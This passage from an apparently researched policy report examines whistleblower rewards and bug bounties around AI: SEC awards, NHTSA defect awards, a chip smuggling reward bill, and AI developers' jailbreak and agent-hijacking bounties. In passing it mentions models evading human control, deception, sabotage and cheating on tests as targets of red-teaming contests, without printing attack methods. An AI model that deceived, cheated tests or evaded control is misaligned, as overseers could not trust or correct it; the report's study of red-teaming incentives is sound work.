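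One case did pass the threshold. Brian Sewell persuaded students in his online cryptocurrency course to invest in a fund that he said would use AI to trade. The SEC said the fund never existed. In February 2024, he and his company agreed to pay about $1.8 million. If a whistleblower had prompted the case and the SEC had collected everything, the award would have been between about $180,000 and $550,000.

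The SEC has alleged much larger frauds at startups. In June 2024 it accused the founder of Joonko, which sold AI recruitment software, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. In April 2025 it accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million with false claims that AI completed customers' purchases. Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had entered the orders by hand. Nate had already run out of money, so the SEC might collect little of even a large judgment, leaving little for a whistleblower award.

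These cases also show that private companies can break securities law. Someone who knows that a private AI startup is lying to its investors can report it to the SEC, even though no short seller could bet against the company.

The SEC has not publicly linked any award to AI washing. It may have made one without the public knowing, because it usually removes the names of the whistleblower and the company from its award orders.

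The SEC has also brought few AI cases recently. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) counted only one AI-related fraud case under the agency's current leadership by the end of March, although the SEC had named AI as a priority and set up a unit that covers it. The law firm notes that the time limit for bringing fraud cases extends beyond the current administration. A tip that today's officials ignore could still interest their successors, but the whistleblower would have to wait even longer.

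The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures. Investors were worried at the time about an AI bubble and circular deals, according to Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that his staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. An employee who knows that an AI company has invented revenue probably has a better chance of getting the SEC's attention than one who knows it has skipped a safety test.

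### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the agreements OpenAI asked its staff to sign. According to their letter, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The complaint came two months after the public dispute over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity but concerned a different obstacle. Even an employee willing to risk her shares would have had less reason to report if she believed she had signed away the award.

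The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under the rule, no one may impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule without suing an employee, because the wording of an agreement may be enough to deter them from reporting.

The SEC had already applied the rule to this kind of waiver. In September 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. Being privately held therefore didn't exempt OpenAI from the rule. In September 2024 seven listed companies paid more than $3 million in total over similar terms.

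OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit agreements. No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known. Debevoise says the SEC has since given less priority to cases under the rule, but the law firm still advises companies to check their agreements against it.

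A whistleblower can earn an award for reporting an illegal agreement if the penalty is large enough. Monolith's penalty was far too small. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for agreements that discouraged clients from contacting the SEC, and an award in a case of that size would be $1.8 million to $5.4 million. At an AI developer, an illegal agreement might be the easiest violation to prove, because the evidence is a document that every departing employee receives.

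### When a safety statement becomes a disclosure to investors

Securities law forbids a company to mislead investors about material facts, meaning facts a reasonable investor would consider important. This applies to a private company raising money from a few funds as well as to a listed one. A company that goes public must also publish a registration statement and then regular reports, which anyone thinking of buying its shares may rely on. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, investors can generally sue the company without showing that it meant to deceive them.

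Safety problems can be material to investors, so misleading statements about them can violate securities law. In September 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX, an airliner involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. After the first crash, Boeing said the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although according to the SEC it already knew that part of the flight control system posed a safety problem. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. A whistleblower whose tip led to a case like this could receive $20 million to $60 million. The SEC penalized Boeing for what it had told investors, because the plane's design was not itself a securities violation.

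A warning that something might happen can also mislead investors if the company knows it already has. Facebook paid $100 million in July 2019 over SEC allegations that for more than two years it had presented misuse of its users' data as a hypothetical risk, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already misused the data. An AI developer could have the same problem if it warned that its models might evade human control when it knew that one already had.

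Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought a large set of safety statements under these rules. The company filed its registration statement in October and amended it in November. The statement's risk section is 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's at its IPO (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In that section, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

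The November amendment also covered Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress that AI speeds up. Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold. It said it based this judgment more on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models than on what it had observed in current ones. There is no sign that this is false, but the statement is specific enough to check against the company's internal records, and both investors and safety researchers can now rely on it.

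Some readers objected to the filing's emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. Both could be right without Anthropic having misled anyone, because a company has a lot of freedom to choose its tone and a registration statement is meant to inform potential investors.

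### Why an honest warning earns no award

Another listed developer might tell investors that it tests every model before release for the ability to help build biological weapons, while an employee has records showing that it skipped the tests for its latest model. If she reports this and the SEC obtains a $50 million penalty, she could receive $5 million to $15 million.

If the same company had told investors that it sometimes releases models without these tests, the SEC would have no false statement to penalize and she would earn nothing, even though the model would be just as dangerous and her records just as good. The program rewards evidence that a company misled investors, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

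The SEC also has to show that a false statement mattered to investors. A developer worth more than a trillion dollars could argue that one skipped test was too minor to affect the value of its shares. The argument would be weaker if the developer sold its models on their safety, or if a failed test would have delayed an important product.

As with government contracts, vague promises are safer for the company than precise ones. Courts usually find a phrase such as "we take safety seriously" too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that silence violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A developer that wants to avoid SEC penalties may therefore have a reason to replace precise safety commitments with general warnings. Its employees would then have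 fewer false statements to report, even if its models were no safer.

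## Rewards for reporting vehicle defects and chip smuggling

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, can pay an engineer who reports a dangerous car a share of the fine if her evidence leads to a large enough one. She doesn't have to show that the carmaker lied to investors or overcharged the government. The Senate has passed a bill that would create a similar reward for reporting the smuggling of AI chips. The vehicle program comes closer to rewarding the discovery of AI failures, because driving software can be the defect. Smuggled chips reach buyers the US government doesn't want to have them, but the AI that runs on them may work perfectly.

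### The vehicle safety program

Congress created the program in December 2015, after General Motors had taken about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The company's own compensation fund linked the switch to 124 deaths.

The law covers employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships. They can report a defect, a breach of a federal safety standard or a failure to tell NHTSA about a problem, if it is likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. The $1 million threshold and the 10 to 30 percent share match the SEC's. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects staff from retaliation, the whistleblower normally has to use it first, unless she reasonably expects retaliation or believes the company already knows.

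The first award went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea. In August 2016 he flew to Washington to tell NHTSA that the company had not done enough about faulty engines. Hyundai fired him that November and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In November 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties of $210 million for recalling 1.6 million vehicles too late and reporting inaccurately to the agency. A year later NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million.

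That was 30 percent of the $81 million the companies had to pay in cash, but less than 12 percent of the total penalty. The rest was either deferred or had to be spent by Hyundai and Kia on safety improvements. Kim had also waited five years, and had taken his risk without knowing how NHTSA would handle a claim, because the agency didn't issue its final rules until December 2024.

### Whether driving software is covered

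The law's definition of a defect covers a vehicle's performance as well as its components. In 2016 NHTSA issued guidance that software counts as vehicle equipment and that its powers extend to automated driving. Manufacturers have since recalled driving software many times. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. An engineer at a company that makes only the driving software should qualify too, because the law counts any maker of vehicle equipment as a part supplier.

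One penalty involving a self-driving car has passed the threshold for a reward. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, and in September 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million penalty. No whistleblower is publicly known to have prompted the case, but an employee whose tip had led to it could have received $150,000 to $450,000.

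Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla technician in Norway who leaked internal files to the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*, has said that NHTSA investigators interviewed him about driving software. But by January 2025, when the final rules took effect, NHTSA had announced no award for a report about automated driving.

The first of the four conditions holds for driving software, since a fine can lead to a payment. The second holds only partly, because a recall is expensive for the manufacturer but isn't a fine, and NHTSA mostly fines companies for reporting defects late or hiding them. A manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists.

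NHTSA's program, like the SEC's, mostly rewards evidence of concealment, but what the company concealed has to be a danger to people. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's software often fails to detect children at dusk. If the company hides her findings for two years and she then goes to NHTSA, she could earn millions. She would get nothing from the program if she told her manager and the company recalled the software that week, because there would be no sanction to share, even though she may have saved lives.

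The size of an award is also limited, because in 2015 Congress capped the penalty for a related series of violations at $105 million, to rise with inflation. At the original cap, the largest possible award was $31.5 million, regardless of how many people the defect had killed.

Defects in automated driving are easier to prove than most AI failures. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, so its staff can compare a whistleblower's records with the company's reports. The agency can also demand documents and test the vehicle.

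The program's main weakness is that NHTSA can pay only people who have worked for the industry. This excludes people outside it, such as a driver who films her car running red lights or a university researcher who shows that a sticker on a road sign can cause the software to make errors. The SEC, by contrast, paid an outsider, Eric Hunsader, for analyzing trading data.

### The chip smuggling bill

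Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions but often can't tell where chips go after the first sale. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each.

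The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the U.S. Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines it collects because of their information. The bill covers export control violations in general, not just chip smuggling, and sets no minimum fine for a reward. Foreigners could claim rewards, which matters because much of the smuggling happens abroad. Outsiders who worked out a violation through their own analysis could also claim them. Whistleblowers would have to submit their tips under penalty of perjury.

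An employer who punished a whistleblower would have to reinstate her and pay double her lost wages, with interest, plus her legal costs. But the bill defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the Commerce Department, so an employee who told only her boss might have no protection, as under the Dodd-Frank Act. The House version, which Rep. Tom Kean offered in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), explicitly protects people who have reported only internally. It also forbids employers to hinder anyone from contacting the department.

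The Senate version lets the department decide whether to pay an award ("may pay"), while the House version requires one ("shall pay") if the fine exceeds $1 million. An employee deciding whether to risk her job by reporting would have more reason to count on an award under the House version, if she expected a fine that large.

### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate passed its version without opposition, but the page then listed that version as "held at the desk" in the House, meaning the House had received it but not yet sent it to a committee.

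Kean tried in June to attach the whistleblower bill, by amendment, to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. Other chip bills have gone further by that route. In July, the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) published a news report that the Senate's defense bill would include the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export control bills to the final package. The whistleblower bill was not among the three named in July. Unless negotiators have added it separately, the House will have to pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, or its sponsors will have to start again.

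### What a tip about TSMC could have earned

Front companies acting for the Chinese technology group Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million AI chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to the *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill. (A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip.) The research firm TechInsights exposed this by taking apart a Huawei chip. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China.

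In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) estimates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting the TSMC case when only half the chips had been made. The estimate is based on a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion. Because BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction, half the chips would mean roughly half the fine, or $500 million, and a 30 percent reward would be $150 million.

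The arithmetic is correct, but it applies the maximum award share to a penalty that was only possible. At the minimum share, the award would be $50 million. It could also be nothing, since Grunewald acknowledges that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil fines without evidence that the company knew about the violation. The insider would have needed evidence of what TSMC's staff knew, as well as where the chips went.

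Even so, a one-in-twenty chance of $50 million is worth $2.5 million, more than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing at OpenAI. Few AI failures could bring the person who finds them close to that much.

The example also shows how a reward could encourage insiders to delay reporting. IAPS estimates the potential reward for the same case at $300 million, because it counts the whole $1 billion. On these figures, an insider could double her maximum reward by waiting until TSMC had made the second half of the chips. However, under the Senate bill, officials must consider how timely a tip was when they set the award, and she would also risk someone else reporting first.

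IAPS says the $300 million could have gone to those who discovered the violation. The Senate text allows only individuals to claim awards, so TechInsights could not have claimed the money as a firm, but the analysts who examined the chip perhaps could have.

### Objections to the chip bill

BIS can't collect large fines from many smugglers, because they are often small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia, with no business in the United States and too little money to pay. If a reseller smuggles $100 million of chips, BIS could in theory fine it $200 million and pay the whistleblower at least $20 million. If BIS can collect only $2 million, the whistleblower gets $200,000 to $600,000, and if it can't collect anything, she gets nothing.

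Grunewald considers this the most serious objection. He replies that many of the companies involved, such as the server maker Supermicro, are large and have a presence in the United States, and that foreign firms such as TSMC have assets or business there. That is a good reason to expect some large awards, but it doesn't help a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer is the only company at fault. Seizing the chips might be the only penalty available in her case. The Senate bill lists forfeited property among the results it is meant to reward, but calculates awards only from fines.

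Someone might also stage a violation to collect the reward. Grunewald answers that conspirators would lose money, because the fine would exceed the reward. His argument doesn't apply to an employee who tricks her employer into an illegal sale and then reports it, since the employer would pay the fine. He knows of no such case under other reward programs.

The law on vehicle defects addresses this risk by denying awards to anyone who deliberately caused the violation without the company's direction. The Senate's chip bill has no such clause. It excludes information that someone obtained by committing a crime, with exceptions, including one for people who told their supervisor at least 120 days earlier. IAPS thinks those exceptions may be too broad. Officials could still refuse to pay someone they suspect of deliberately causing a violation, because the Senate text leaves awards to their discretion.

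Slow payment could deter honest whistleblowers. Grunewald warns that insiders are unlikely to risk their careers if a reward takes a decade to arrive. Supporters point to the bill's deadline, which gives BIS 60 days to decide whether a tip is credible and, if it is, open an investigation. But the Senate weakened the rest of the timetable. The original bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), would have required BIS to finish most investigations within 180 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The version that passed allows BIS "a reasonable amount of time" to finish and requires updates only every 90 days.

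BIS may not have the staff to move quickly. Grunewald wrote that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia in June 2025. IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads as well as more of them, that BIS's funding rose 23 percent for fiscal 2026, and that the program could pay for its own investigators.

A new fund would pay those investigators. Grunewald expected it to start with the fines that BIS already collects, a median of $13 million a year since 1996. But under the Senate text, only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information would go into the fund, so BIS would have to pay the first investigators from its ordinary budget. At the end of each year, BIS would also have to return any money the fund didn't need for expenses and outstanding awards. The House version would let the fund keep at least $100 million.

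### Why these harms drew reward laws

The Treasury Department already pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and some chip smuggling involves both. But according to IAPS, a civil fine from BIS doesn't count toward a Treasury award, so a tip about an illegal export alone may earn nothing. The new bill would make such tips eligible for a reward.

Congress could take this approach with chips and cars because the agencies responsible already had rules to enforce and could impose large fines. An exporter needs a license to send certain chips to certain countries, and a carmaker has five working days to report a safety defect. A shipping record or an internal email can show that a company broke these rules. Congress only had to promise part of the fine to the person who supplied the evidence.

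Politics helped too, because General Motors' defective ignition switch had killed people while employees knew about the defect, and both parties want to keep advanced chips from China. The chip bill also needs no new appropriation, because fines are supposed to cover its cost.

The law can cover an AI failure without describing it in advance, as it does for cars. No federal standard specifies how often driving software may miss a pedestrian, but NHTSA can decide case by case whether a fault creates an unreasonable risk, order a recall, and fine a company that hid the problem. A chatbot's developer has no comparable duty to report a dangerous defect to a federal agency, so it can't be fined in this way for hiding one.

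## Bug bounties and prizes paid by AI companies

An outsider who finds a dangerous flaw in a chatbot can rarely claim a share of a fine, but the developer may pay for the finding. Software companies have offered bug bounties since the 1990s, and the largest AI developers now do too. People who have never worked in the industry can earn one. Payment doesn't depend on a lawsuit, a penalty or a fall in the share price, but the company whose product is at fault sets the terms.

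### From submission to payment

Anthropic runs its public security bounty through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. A researcher first checks the scope, meaning the products and types of flaw that Anthropic will pay for. She may break into only her own accounts, which she must register under a HackerOne email address. She may not exploit a flaw further than is needed to prove it exists, and she may not keep other people's data if she comes across it.

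Her report must include a working demonstration and steps that Anthropic's staff can repeat. If they can't reproduce the flaw from her report, she gets nothing. The staff then judge whether the flaw is real, new and serious, which is called triage. When several people report the same flaw, Anthropic pays only the first. Several flaws with a single cause earn one bounty. A report that only leads Anthropic to add a warning to its documentation may earn $100.

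A bounty hunter usually has to accept the company's decision on a report, whereas a relator can ask a judge to overrule the company she accuses. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, for example, Microsoft keeps "sole discretion" to reject reports it considers out of scope.

The company may also control publication. Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone that a flaw exists until it has given written confirmation. It says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. That is reasonable while attackers could still use the flaw, but the rules set no deadline for Anthropic. Google automatically makes reports about its Chrome browser public 14 weeks after it marks the flaw as fixed. For most of its other programs, Google reviews each request to publish a report on its bounty site and can refuse.

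### What the companies pay for security flaws

The table shows the latest known maximum rewards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. An agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as sending emails.

| Program | Maximum | Pays for | Doesn't pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT | Harmful or false answers |
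| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaked company secrets, evasion of account bans | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | $50,000 | A jailbreak that works on all of its test questions | Other harmful behavior |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks (private) | $35,000 | New jailbreaks that work on a set of biology questions | Other harmful behavior |
| Google, AI products | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Hijacked AI systems, data leaks, theft of a model | Jailbreaks, false answers |
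| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | $30,000, more at its discretion | Security flaws that affect customers | Harmful or false answers |

OpenAI raised its security payments in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the highest sum is for exceptional critical findings. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product normally earns up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The rest of the $172,000 comes from bonuses for good reports, loyal researchers and limited-time campaigns.

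OpenAI's average bug bounty payment has been far smaller than its maximum. When the program started in April 2023, the maximum was $20,000, and OpenAI paid an average of $1,287.50 for the first 14 flaws (Fortune, 2023). In March 2025 the company raised the maximum to $100,000 (eWeek, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). A year later the program had rewarded 417 flaws, but the average payment over the latest three months was $590.95 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*).

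The first researchers may have found unusually serious flaws, so the averages don't prove that OpenAI became less generous. But the averages do show that the maximum is a poor guide to what most finders earn. An engineer who values her time at $100 an hour would have to find a flaw and write it up in less than six hours to break even on a payment of $590.95, and she earns nothing for the days when she finds no flaw.

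Google set up a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with the highest payments for reporting attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions on a victim's behalf. By then it had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. The maximum reward, including bonuses, is $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

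Microsoft's rewards depend on the severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. For a flaw that it rates critical and that could let an attacker insert malicious code into Copilot, Microsoft pays $30,000 for a high-quality report and $10,000 for a low-quality one. Reports of critical flaws that leak information earn between $4,000 and $12,000. Microsoft (2025) paid $17 million in a year through all its bounties, but most of its products are not AI systems.

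### What they pay for harmful model behavior

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). That month Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which works across many dangerous questions. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a higher maximum of $25,000.

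OpenAI has a similar program for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak worked on all five test questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward and made the program permanent. Researchers have to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which could stop someone who finds a serious danger from warning the public.

These programs pay people who find harmful model behavior, but only if it involves a danger the company has already chosen to test. For example, a researcher who found that a model encouraged delusions in vulnerable users could not claim a reward offered for finding biological risks in that model, however strong her evidence.

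In March 2026, OpenAI opened a broader safety bounty to the public (OpenAI, 2026). It covers agents that outsiders can trick into harmful actions or into leaking a user's data. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways to get around account bans, which mainly affect OpenAI itself. Researchers can submit other flaws that lead directly to user harm, but they must identify a specific fix. That could exclude a chatbot that often gives bad medical advice, because there may be no known way to stop it without retraining the model. At launch the bounty paid up to $7,500, while OpenAI was offering up to $100,000 for security flaws.

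The other companies accept some reports about harmful behavior without promising to pay for them. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers from its security bounty, but gives an email address for reporting them. In July 2026 it opened a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model help with cyberattacks, but didn't mention a reward in the announcement. Microsoft has a reporting category called "AI derived harm", but typically doesn't pay a bounty for these reports.

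*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the programs as too narrow and unambitious. The post reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six flaws, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. That is plausible given Quinn's figures from a few days after the launch, which showed two awards averaging $500. But the post says the program began in July 2025, while OpenAI announced it publicly only on March 25, 2026, so the post makes six awards look worse than they are.

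The author also objects to the requirement that a flaw be reproducible at least 50 percent of the time. According to its announcement, OpenAI applies that rule only to attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent. The author's post also quotes rules under which OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their effects are serious and the researcher can show the result was not a fluke.

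Other figures need smaller corrections. The post's $20,000 maximum for Google leaves out bonuses, and OpenAI doubled its $25,000 biology reward a month later. Anthropic's $35,000 maximum also comes from the post and is higher than the sums in the company's 2024 and 2025 announcements.

Even with these corrections, the public safety bounty had paid very little. The author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but too few people may be looking, or OpenAI may be rejecting good reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish its decisions. The author wants companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, so that researchers can judge whether a search is worth their time.

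### Contests and bias bounties

Contests sometimes pay for behavior that the standing bounties exclude. In August 2025 OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding previously unknown flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI suggested looking for deception, sabotage and attempts to cheat on tests. Entrants could run the model on their own computers, so OpenAI couldn't ban them or change the model before the judges repeated their tests. But OpenAI had fixed the prize fund in advance, so it would not grow if someone found a much worse danger than expected.

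Prize money can amount to little per success or per hour of work when many people compete for it. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a contest to make AI agents break their rules, with about $171,800 in prizes. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times, so the prizes came to less than $3 per success. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to break through eight levels of safeguards on a demonstration model. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four people passed every level. Anthropic paid out $55,000, or about $15 per hour. Many participants presumably took part for the challenge or the reputation, since most won nothing.

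In 2021, Twitter held a contest that paid for evidence of bias in the code it used to crop pictures. It published the code and invited people to show how the code could harm users. Bogdan Kulynych won the first prize of $3,500 by showing that the code favored faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. Entrants didn't have to find a security flaw or show that Twitter had broken a law. But Twitter dismissed most of the team behind the contest in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and the contest did not become a regular program.

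### Why harmful behavior is hard to price

Google argued in 2025 that a bounty is the wrong format for jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content. It prefers users to report bad answers through the product, where its staff can see the context and look for patterns across many reports. OpenAI describes such issues as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes" in its rules, which the June critique quotes. If a website fails to check a password, an engineer can correct the code and confirm that the flaw is gone. But a model trained to refuse one dangerous question may still answer it when it is worded differently.

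A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next. If a flaw appears with probability r on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)^n

A reviewer who tries five times has a 97 percent chance of seeing a flaw that appears half the time. If the flaw appears once in a hundred attempts, she needs about 300 tries for a 95 percent chance. A 50 percent rule therefore saves reviewers a lot of work, especially when each attempt requires setting up an agent with an email account and a set of files.

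But an unreliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If an attack hijacks an agent 20 percent of the time and a criminal sends it to ten people, there is an 89 percent chance of at least one victim. Under the 50 percent rule, the researcher who reported it would have no right to a reward. The critic wants a much lower threshold, or none, because a terrorist needs only one successful jailbreak. A company could instead require the finder to disclose every attempt, then estimate how often the attack works and set the payment accordingly.

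Finders can also produce failures almost at will by prompting a chatbot until it gives a terrible answer. If a company had paid $500 for each success in the Gray Swan contest, it would have owed at least $30 million. Many of those successes probably had the same underlying causes, but it is hard to tell whether two failures of a language model come from the same flaw. This helps explain why companies reserve their larger payments for universal jailbreaks.

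People also disagree about how serious a failure is. In June 2026 a flaw that Amazon researchers had found in Anthropic's Fable model led the US government to shut down both Fable and its sister model, Mythos. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, examined the flaw and agreed that the jailbreak was easy, but thought that Fable's value to people defending computer systems outweighed the risk that attackers would use it (Kahn 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). If a bounty had depended on the harm, the Amazon researchers and Anthropic could have disagreed widely about how much the finding was worth.

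After the models returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort an attack needs and how easily others could discover the method. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

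The scale makes sense as a measure of risk, and Google (2023) applied a similar test when it excluded harms that were already possible with other tools. Anthropic hasn't attached payments to its ratings. If it did, a finder's reward would depend on events she can't control. She could spend months on a jailbreak that loses its value when a rival company releases a model that does the same thing without one.

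### Machine-written reports

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Someone can send out hundreds in the hope that one earns a bounty, and reviewers have to spend time disproving each one.

This ended the bounty at curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, complained throughout 2025 about worthless submissions, and curl stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. His *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) says that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and nearly all showed signs of AI use. But the worthless reports had mostly stopped, and 15 to 16 percent of submissions described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the AI boom.

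Removing the money may have driven away people who sent reports only on the chance of being paid. AI tools also improved over the same months, so curl's experience doesn't show how many of the junk reports the bounty had caused. It does show that good reports can overwhelm a small team too. *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would refuse all vulnerability reports in July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

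Larger organizations have also had trouble with invalid automated reports. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting most new reports to its bounty program for open-source software, which paid between $100 and $31,337. It blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", and expects to give an update in early 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google's bounty program for AI products stayed open.

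The Internet Bug Bounty, which software companies fund jointly, paid more than $1.5 million from 2012 until it paused new submissions. HackerOne attributed the pause to AI helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js, a volunteer project that relied on the fund, then had to stop paying people who reported flaws in its software. Another correct report is worth little to a project that already has more confirmed flaws than it can fix.

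Companies with more staff have tried to filter the reports instead, and OpenAI even raised its payments a month after Google's pause. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. HackerOne now uses AI agents to help its customers check submissions, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. These filters work best when a reviewer or a machine can run the demonstration to see whether it succeeds. A report that a chatbot subtly manipulates lonely users would take much longer to check.

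### Bounties that grow with the money at risk

Cryptocurrency projects pay some of the largest bug bounties. Many projects on Immunefi, a bounty platform for the industry, offer 10 percent of the money a critical flaw puts at risk, up to a cap. Someone who reported a flaw that exposed $50 million would earn $5 million, or $2 million if that were the project's cap.

In February 2022 a researcher who uses the name satya0x found a flaw that could have locked up users' funds in Wormhole, a system for moving assets between blockchains. Wormhole paid him $10 million, more than 20 times the total Google had paid for flaws in its AI products by October 2025.

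Cryptocurrency software makes such payments easier to calculate. The balance at risk is usually visible on a public ledger, and a researcher can prove the flaw by carrying out the theft on a private copy of the blockchain. The people running the project also know that a dishonest finder could take the money instead of reporting the problem. Wormhole had lost about $320 million to a hacker earlier that month, so paying $10 million to prevent another loss must have looked cheap. The project still sets its own maximum payment and can dispute a report.

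An AI developer could copy this approach for agents that handle money. If an attack could make an agent empty a $1 million account, a 10 percent bounty would be $100,000. But when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the harm has no recorded dollar amount, and the developer may never have to pay for it. A developer that offered a percentage of such harm would be choosing to pay for losses that other people currently bear under the law.

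### Safe harbor and shared flaw reports

Researchers who test for failures outside a bounty's scope can also lose access to the model. Anthropic's security bounty includes a safe harbor from legal action for researchers who act in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides whether they did, and the terms include no promise to keep their accounts open. The bounty excludes harmful answers from the model, so researchers who test for those can't safely assume that the safe harbor covers them.

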